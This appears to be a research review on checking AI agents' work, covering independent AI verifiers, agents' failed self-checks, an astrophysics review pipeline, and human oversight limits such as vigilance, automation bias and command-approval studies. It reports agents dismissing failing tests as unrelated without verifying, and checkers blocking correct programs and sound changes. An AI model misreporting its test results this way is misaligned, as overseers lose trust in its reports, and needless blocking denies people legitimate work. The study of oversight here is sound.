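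A builder agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service from its specification, along with its own tests. A verifier running on either Sonnet 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then wrote more tests in a fresh context, first from the specification alone and then with the builder's code in view. The researchers repeated this five times for each service and counted a fault as detected if at least one valid test failed on it.

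| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider's model, specification then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

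With 46 faults and five runs, each set of tests had 230 chances to find a fault. The builder's tests missed 34 of these chances, and the full set from the same model in a fresh context missed 10. The fresh-context tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's tests did better on one, and the two sets tied on the other 34. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006).

The builder's tests were incomplete. For example, the specification tied a payment's identification key to the user so that a retry in a new session would not create a second payment. The builder programmed this correctly every time but never tested it. As a result, its tests missed two faults of this type, including one in the payment keys, in all ten chances. The fresh verifier caught them in six of the ten.

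The fresh context may not fully explain the verifier's results. The verifier also used about 126,000 additional tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per service, and it saw altered versions of the program that its first tests had failed to catch, so that it could add better tests. No builder got the same extra time and help to improve its own tests. A company that wants to know whether it needs a separate checker or only more testing would have to compare the two directly.

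In every run, every set of tests, including those from the other provider, missed the same fault in the equipment-loans service, so the checks were not at all independent for that fault.

Sonnet 5.5 did better on 13 faults and GPT-5.5, the other provider's model, on none. This seems to contradict the case for diversity, but the result is inconclusive because the study compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, and it used little more than half as many tokens. A fairer test would use two models that find the same number of faults on their own, and check whether they find different ones.

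The study also can't show whether any of these checkers would have stopped a bad release, because the builder's finished program was correct in all 15 runs. Every detected fault had been planted, and agents' real faults may be harder or easier to find.

### Correct programs that the checker blocked

All 15 programs were correct, so blocking any of them would have been a false alarm. If a single failed test were enough to block a release, the fresh verifier from the same model would have blocked 14 programs, the other provider's model four, and the builder's own tests none.

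Most of this came from a mistake in the researchers' test software. It ran every test without input values, so tests that needed them failed on every program, even the reference version. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers counted as invalid. They had already excluded invalid tests from the detection rates, so the mistake cannot have inflated those. After they ran the affected tests properly, the fresh verifier still blocked eight correct programs and the other provider's model blocked none.

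Only 0.7% of the fresh verifier's tests were wrong, but a few wrong tests can block many correct programs. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs will fail at least one (1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 50%). Two blocks remained after every test that failed on the reference version was removed. In both cases, the verifier tested that the service accepted passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode, which the specification neither required nor forbade.

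An AI checker that may block work on its own therefore needs a quick way to settle disputes. In this study, the builder could reject a test that contradicted the specification, and no wrong test made a correct program faulty.

### Agents that check their own work

Agents do much worse when they have to notice their own earlier mistakes. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each extending one software feature in 2 to 10 stages. An agent worked in a single session and built each stage on its own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agent never learned the results.

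The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of cases and ended with a working feature in 28.5%. A stage's new behaviour worked 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed and 22.6% when it had failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents that did notice fixed the error in 34 of 50 cases, so the main obstacle was noticing it.

(AI models labelled what the agents had noticed. A human who labelled 60 of these stages without seeing their answers agreed on 56.)

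The agents' own tests barely indicated whether the new behaviour worked. It worked in 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's tests passing, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Agents also often dismissed failing tests without checking. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but it had verified this on the earlier code in only 23 of those.

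Nobody had asked these agents to look for earlier errors, but in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), some agents had instructions to write checks. The agents in this study wrote programs for five kinds of task, such as playing an arcade game or managing the capacity of an online service, and improved them over several rounds. The programs then ran without the agent while the researchers changed something in the environment. A program failed if it lost more than half its performance.

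The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of the failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo, 64% in the online service and 89% in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They caught all eight failures in the fifth task, the survival game Craftax. The samples were small, and AppWorld is the only task where one can be confident that the checks miss more than half of the failures.

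One Seaquest program has to rescue divers with a submarine, and a check confirmed that each pickup increased the number of divers on board by one. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver and rescues fell to zero, but the check never raised an alarm because it had no pickups to test. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes dropped below half the usual number missed only 7% of the Seaquest failures.

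Codex could repair most of the failures its checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all 55 in AppWorld. In simulated ten-day runs, perfect repair barely helped if it had to wait for the original checks to report a failure, whereas better detection recovered most of the lost performance.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers added a paragraph telling Codex that only its own checks would call it back, its miss rate in new sets of programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. With the same paragraph, three openly available models still had miss rates between 84% and 100% in AppWorld. Poor self-checking therefore results partly from inadequate instructions, at least for the strongest agent in the study.

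### An astrophysics pipeline that stopped 64 of 65 defects

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents analyse X-ray data from space and write the software tools they need. A new tool first has to pass automatic checks, such as whether its tests give the same result twice. Then a model from a different provider reviews the code, and a person decides whether the tool joins the trusted collection.

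Zhou planted 65 defects, such as a reversed sign or a test that could never fail. Automatic checks stopped 18 from entering the working collection, and the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the remaining 47.

The reviewer has advantages that an agent in FeatureArc lacks. It did not write the code, it has no memory of earlier submissions, and it only has to decide whether one limited change is sound. It can also compare the code with the tool's written brief. The automatic checks are ordinary software, so they don't share a language model's misreadings. Since all of these differ at once, the comparison can't show which of them matters most.

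The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. Still, it correctly identified the defect in 44 of the 46 cases where it stopped one, and many of its objections to sound changes pointed to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests. But where defects are rare, most of the rejected changes would be sound. If 2% of 10,000 changes were defective, the pipeline would stop about 197 of the 200 defects and reject about 5,700 of the 9,800 sound changes, or 29 for every defect it stopped.

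The catch rate is probably also too high. Zhou tested eight models as reviewers on these same 47 defects and chose the one that caught the most. The models caught between 31 and 46. Eleven of the defects came from objections that the chosen reviewer had raised in earlier work, so it was already known to find errors like those. A new set of defects planted by someone else would be a better test.

A high rejection rate is tolerable in this pipeline because an agent can revise its code and resubmit it, up to five times by default. Even so, three of ten trials with one coding model ended without a tool because the reviewer still objected. The mail-order company could accept false rejections for the few merges that destroy the only copy of a record, but not for thousands of routine ones.

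### What the person still has to decide

A checker can only compare the work with what somebody has written down. Suppose a company has a rule that two records with the same name and address belong to one customer. The agent follows the rule and merges the records of a mother and daughter who share a name and live together. A checker that compares the merge with the rule will approve it, and checkers from other providers would do the same. Somebody who knows the customers has to notice that the rule is wrong.

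AI can help by pointing out gaps in a specification. In the study by Sion and April, the verifiers that started from the specification alone flagged at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. But none flagged the question of whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which was deliberately left open in the specification. Even when a model identifies a good question, the answer depends on what the company wants.

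Sion and April suggest that, before the agent starts work, a person should approve a list of what the checks must demonstrate. For the merging agent, the list could include "no merge joins two people with different birth dates". The list's length depends on the number of requirements, not the amount of code, so a person could still read it even when the code is too long to read. The proposal is attractive but untested, because the study gave its verifiers the specification directly and involved no human reviewers.

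The person also has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A checker might report that it compared birth dates for 9,000 merges and found no date for the other 390. It can't decide whether the company should go ahead with those 390, because that depends on how much harm a wrong merge would do and to whom. A list of what nobody has checked is more useful for this decision than a single score or a simple approval.

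The checker itself also has to be checked. In Sion and April's study, the test software was faulty, and hundreds of tests failed even on the program that the researchers knew to be correct. Running every new check on known good work before relying on it would have exposed this fault, and running it on known bad work would show whether it catches errors.

The researchers learned of the defect from the builder, which objected that the tests were being run without their inputs. The builder was right, but an agent's objection is not enough by itself, as the many unverified excuses in FeatureArc show. Whoever settles such a dispute should ask for evidence, such as the result of the same test on the earlier code.

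In one study, an AI's suggestions for checking its own answers did not make reviewers more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language, along with answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, the participants got 74% right. Those who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up got 73%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without any research would have scored 75%.

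The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, often because they had found nothing that contradicted it. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions would have led a layperson towards the right answer. These participants had no expertise and no decisive source to consult. A clerk who has to settle a disputed merge is better placed if the company has kept the original order forms, because two different birth dates on the forms are enough to reject the merge.

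## Missed rare errors, fading attention and lost skill

A clerk with both order forms in front of her can still overlook that the birth dates differ. Researchers who study radar operators, radiologists and pilots have described four reasons why capable people miss errors like this.

The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection the longer a person watches for rare signals. The *prevalence effect* is the rise in the miss rate when targets are rare, and it can affect someone who has just started work. *Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People can lose it when a machine does the work. *Skill loss* is the decline of an ability a person no longer practises.

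| Problem | What it might look like at the mail-order company |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Ana misses merges at eleven o'clock that she would have caught at nine |
| Prevalence effect | She misses a larger share of bad merges after the company buys a better agent |
| Loss of situation awareness | She doesn't know that the agent changed its matching rule an hour ago |
| Skill loss | After a year of approving merges, she is worse at comparing two records herself |

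A break may restore Ana's attention, but it won't make errors more common or tell her what the agent did while she was away.

### Two hours in front of a clock

The classic vigilance experiment dates from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch for submarines. Norman Mackworth described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a blank clock face for two hours. Its pointer jumped forward once a second, and about 12 times every half-hour it made a double jump, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the miss rate rose only slightly after that. Double jumps were equally rare throughout, so rarity alone can't explain why the volunteers missed more of them as time passed.

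Psychologists have found similar declines many times since, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame boredom and a wandering mind. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that the task wears people out. Parasuraman found in 1979 that people become worse at telling signals from non-signals mainly when events come quickly and they have to compare each one with something in memory. In other tasks, much of the decline comes from people becoming more reluctant to report a signal.

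An agent's trace scrolling past on a screen resembles the fast task. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent live, and a request for approval stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiology. The signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a radiologist can look at an image for as long as she likes. Mackworth's result is therefore most relevant to live monitoring, and applying it to agents is still an inference from other work.

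### Rare targets

The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is closer to what happens at approval. In an experiment reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the effect in searches for driving hazards, dangerous items in baggage and signs of cancer.

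Experts also miss more targets when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because a false alarm in the clinic sends a woman for further tests, while one in the session had no such consequence.

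*Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, an article in Scientific American, suggests that rarity might explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. According to the article, these misses don't mean that a radiologist failed to do her job, and she can't prevent them just by reminding herself that the search is important.

A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the merging agent errs in 2% of runs and one error in twenty involves a mother and daughter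 with the same name, Ana encounters that kind of error in 0.1% of runs.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) was the main challenge to the 2005 result. It found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves, so a button for taking back the last approval may not solve most of the problem. Haste probably explains more of the misses in simple searches than in cluttered ones.

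### Why a careful reviewer can miss nine errors in ten

*Signal detection theory* separates two reasons a reviewer may miss an error. She may be unable to tell good work from bad, or she may need a lot of evidence before she objects.

Suppose Ana forms an impression of how wrong each merge looks. On her scale, correct merges average 0 and wrong ones average 2. Both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is her *sensitivity*, written d′, so here d′ = 2. Her *threshold*, or criterion, is the point on the scale above which she rejects a merge.

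The neutral threshold is 1, halfway between the averages. It is one standard deviation below the average wrong merge, so she catches 84% of wrong merges, and one standard deviation above the average correct merge, so she mistakenly rejects 16% of correct ones.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. If p is the share of merges that are wrong, Ana should reject a merge when:

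(likelihood of this impression if wrong) / (likelihood if correct) > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For these two bell curves, the left side at an impression x equals e^(d′(x − d′/2)). Solving for x gives:

best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln{[(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]}

If 1% of merges are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, the best threshold is 1 + ½ × ln 99, or about 3.3. This is 1.3 standard deviations above the average wrong merge, so Ana catches only about 10% of the errors. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the 99s cancel, the logarithm is zero, and the neutral threshold is best again. In 10,000 merges, of which 100 are wrong, the results would be:

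| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Wrong merges caught | Correct merges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 times as much | 2.1 | 44 | 158 |
| 99 times as much | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |

Ana's sensitivity is the same in every row, so a low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean a reviewer is careless. In the first row she makes 95 mistakes (90 misses and 5 false alarms), the fewest she could make at any threshold. Approving everything without looking would produce 100 mistakes, so her review reduces the total by only 5.

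The threshold that suits Ana may not suit the company. If colleagues complain about every merge she wrongly holds up, but nobody traces a bad merge back to her, she has good reason to choose a threshold near 3.3. If missing a bad merge costs the company 99 times as much as wrongly holding up a good one, its losses will be nearly three times as high as they would be at the neutral threshold.

A company can estimate sensitivity if it knows both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

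d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the earlier example, the reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 20% after the company bought a better agent, but she still rejected 5% of correct merges. Her sensitivity would have fallen from 1.9 to 0.8. If only her threshold had moved, she would have rejected about 0.3% of correct merges, or about 30 instead of 500 in the batch of 10,000.

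(The model simplifies a great deal. A shared address and a missing birth date are different kinds of evidence, and Ana may not weigh them on one scale.)

### Sensitivity or threshold

In visual search, making targets rarer mostly raises the amount of evidence people need before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 40% to 60% of trials had a target and searches where 1% to 30% did. The standardised effect of rarity on this evidence threshold was 1.8 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was 0.13, and its interval included zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

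The threshold effect is probably smaller than reported. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the effect seems reliable, because the range Caruso and colleagues predict for future studies lies entirely on the same side of zero.

The threshold moved further in studies that gave people feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of agents seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But nothing visibly goes wrong after most approvals, and reviewers may take this as confirmation that they were right.

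Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they included more borderline items in a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a bad merge might therefore start rejecting harmless ones. Approving an agent's work involves both searching for errors and judging what counts as one. The search experiments give reason to expect more misses when errors are rare, but they don't settle how reviewers of agents will respond.

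### Approving one command after another

The most direct evidence about people who approve an agent's actions comes from the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, which the company used to justify its automated check. The 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The researchers changed only the text of the permission request, so nothing dangerous ran.

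The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so a tester reviewing the commands it allowed would have stopped about 5% of its misses. If the check and the testers had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

Testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and may not show fading attention. The testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly all along. Even if the same people did get worse, they may have learned that the requests were nearly always harmless, which would be closer to the prevalence effect than to tiredness.

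Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.8, which would mean they were poor at recognising danger. If they refused only 0.1%, d′ would be about 2, as in Ana's case, and they would mainly have been reluctant to refuse. They may also have trusted the agent or cared little about what happened to a test environment.

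Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often the automated check made each kind of mistake. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This second sample is small, but its actions are closer to an agent's honest mistakes than researchers' made-up commands are. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

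The check works in two stages, and its designers also had to choose a threshold for blocking actions. The fast first stage is instructed to block when in doubt. On its own, it missed 6.6% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reconsiders the actions the first one flags, which removes most of the false alarms but lets more unauthorised actions through. The post concedes that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

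Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The company did not assign users to either mode at random, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

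A stronger argument for the change is that many users had already stopped approving each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. About 62% of users had used that mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. For these users, the automated check may add a check where there was none. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

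The experiment shows that people can miss most dangerous commands when an agent repeatedly asks for approval, at least in a test environment. It can't show whether the cause was tiredness, learned expectations or indifference, because it neither varied how often dangerous commands appeared nor tested the same person on several of them.

### Twice as much code to review

Reviewers can fail because they have too much work, even if their attention and skill stay the same. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's completed *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code) within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

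Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
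| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Since the total had tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests now had no human review. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about as much detailed review as before while the rest of the work grew. Some of the fall in human review was due to company policy, because late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

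The damage, if any, is hard to see. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures don't capture defects that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. The study also measured how much people reviewed rather than how many errors they missed, and a reviewer who approved a change without comment may still have read it carefully.

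It also covers only one company, which was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools. Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Changes with traceable AI involvement were less likely to get a human review than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

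*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers who owned little of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than even core members did. When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He and colleagues found no such increase, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion.

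More automation may not make reviewers' work easier. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews.

### Losing track of the work

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators then take over in unusual conditions, without recent practice or a clear idea of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the most investment in training. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

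In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make decisions in a simulated car-navigation task, either alone or with a computer system that did varying amounts of the deciding. When the system failed, people who had used it took longer to decide than people who had worked alone. Those who had used full automation also understood the situation less well, although they had noticed the basic facts about as well. A reviewer might likewise read every line of an agent's trace without understanding what the agent is doing.

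Later evidence is divided. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among licensed operators in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms, and questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work.

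For agents, the evidence so far is mainly developers' self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs, citing developers who felt mentally distant from the code they had to review and found even simple problems hard to fix. Their argument is plausible, particularly for users who leave an agent running for an hour, but self-reports don't measure how much worse people become at catching errors.

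### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, looked at how doctors performed without the software after four Polish centres introduced it.

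In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors had found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies that they did without the software. A fall of six percentage points in so short a time is alarming, but the study only compared two periods, so the patients may have differed or something else may have changed.

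A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
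|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after removal, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish study's estimate of 31% lower odds looks unlikely.

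Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. That would be of little help to the mail-order company, because Ana, like the Polish doctors, keeps working with the AI system.

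Neither study involved an agent, and the doctors in both still did the whole examination themselves. Ana no longer merges records, so she might lose more skill than they did. But she still compares two records whenever she checks a merge properly. Whether this is enough practice probably depends on whether she opens the order forms or only reads the agent's summary.

New clerks may never acquire the skill, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues raise for people who learn a task with an agent from the start. The Norwegian trial didn't test this risk, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined.

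## Accepting a wrong answer because a machine gave it

Ana may be rested and well practised, with both order forms open, and still approve a bad merge because the agent proposed it. This is automation bias, in which a person gives a machine's answer more weight than the available evidence warrants. It can cause a *commission error*, in which a person acts wrongly because the machine recommended it, as when Ana approves a merge despite two different birth dates. It can also cause an *omission error*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the agent usually flags doubtful merges, Ana may not look closely at one it hasn't flagged.

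Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency and anchoring. *Complacency* means checking a machine too little because one assumes it works. It concerns how people monitor, while automation bias concerns what they decide, although poor monitoring often leads to poor decisions. *Anchoring* means being swayed by an answer one has already seen, whoever gave it. Ana's mistake has little to do with machines if a note from Ben would have swayed her just as much.

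*Justified reliance* means accepting a machine's answer because the evidence supports doing so. Anyone who relies on an imperfect machine in this way will still sometimes accept a wrong answer.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides the bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the machine without checking contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Putting both birth dates on the approval screen would help a reviewer who never opens the order forms, but not one who sees that the dates differ and assumes that the agent must know better.

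### A system that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the agent is right about 99% of its merges, and Ana approves one that turns out to be wrong. This doesn't show that she was biased, because if she had only the agent's answer to go on, the odds were 99 to 1 that the merge was right.

It depends on what else she knew, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out:

odds that the merge is wrong = (share of merges that are wrong / share that are correct) × (how often this evidence appears in wrong merges / how often it appears in correct ones)

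Before Ana looks at anything, the odds are 1 to 99. With some invented figures for the evidence, they change as follows:

| What Ana sees | Appears in wrong merges | Appears in correct merges | Chance that the merge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's answer | – | – | 1% |
| Two different telephone numbers | 50% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Two different birth dates | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

Many customers change their telephone number, so approving the merge in the second row is still reasonable unless a bad merge is about 20 times as harmful as a wrongly rejected one. Approving the merge in the third row is a commission error, and a reviewer who approves it because of the agent's record gives that record too much weight.

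If Ana never opened the forms, her reliance was justified under the break-even rule provided a clerk could easily reverse the merge, but probably not if the merge destroyed the only copy of a record.

Jovchevski and colleagues also count a mistake as biased only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when every other instrument is consistent with it has made a mistake, but not a biased one. They exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload as well. A senior engineer who has to approve more code than anyone could read may accept wrong changes without placing any special trust in AI.

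Another approach is to compare people who had the machine with people who didn't. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots in a simulator had an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. The automated checklist can therefore account for only about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

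Comparing people who receive a machine's advice with people who don't can be unfair if it includes only cases where the machine was wrong. People who sensibly give some weight to good advice will do worse than unaided people when the advice is wrong and better when it is right. To show bias, a researcher needs either results from all the cases or a task in which the evidence clearly contradicted the machine.

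Automation bias is hard to prove outside a laboratory. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision will rarely prove it, and that someone has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. For a merge, the order forms may show whether the decision was right. When the decision is whom to interview for a job, people may disagree about the right answer even afterwards.

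### Silent alarms and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, reported their position at points on a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

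Of the 100 events over eight sessions, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right, so it was clear which evidence deserved more weight.

| Type of event | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
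| Aid gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The last figure in the third row follows from the others by subtraction. For the six unannounced events, any response counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

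According to the summary of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA report, this is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. If they had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed in about 20% of events. But these figures treat every error as equally harmful. If an error did more than 1.8 times as much harm when the aid failed as when it worked, the students would have been better off without it.

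On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but they put the figures at 81% and 82%. Skitka and colleagues explained automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's message instead of looking for themselves. In later work, they found only a weak relationship between following wrong instructions and believing that computers make better decisions. Other researchers blame excessive trust, but the students' low estimates favour the shortcut explanation, at least for people who have to watch several things at once.

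Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on operators in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend largely on where people direct their attention. They found both problems in novices and experts, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent automation bias. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, they also thought the bias was stronger when a machine recommended a specific action than when it only helped with the analysis. If so, an agent that asks a person to approve a finished merge is a risky design.

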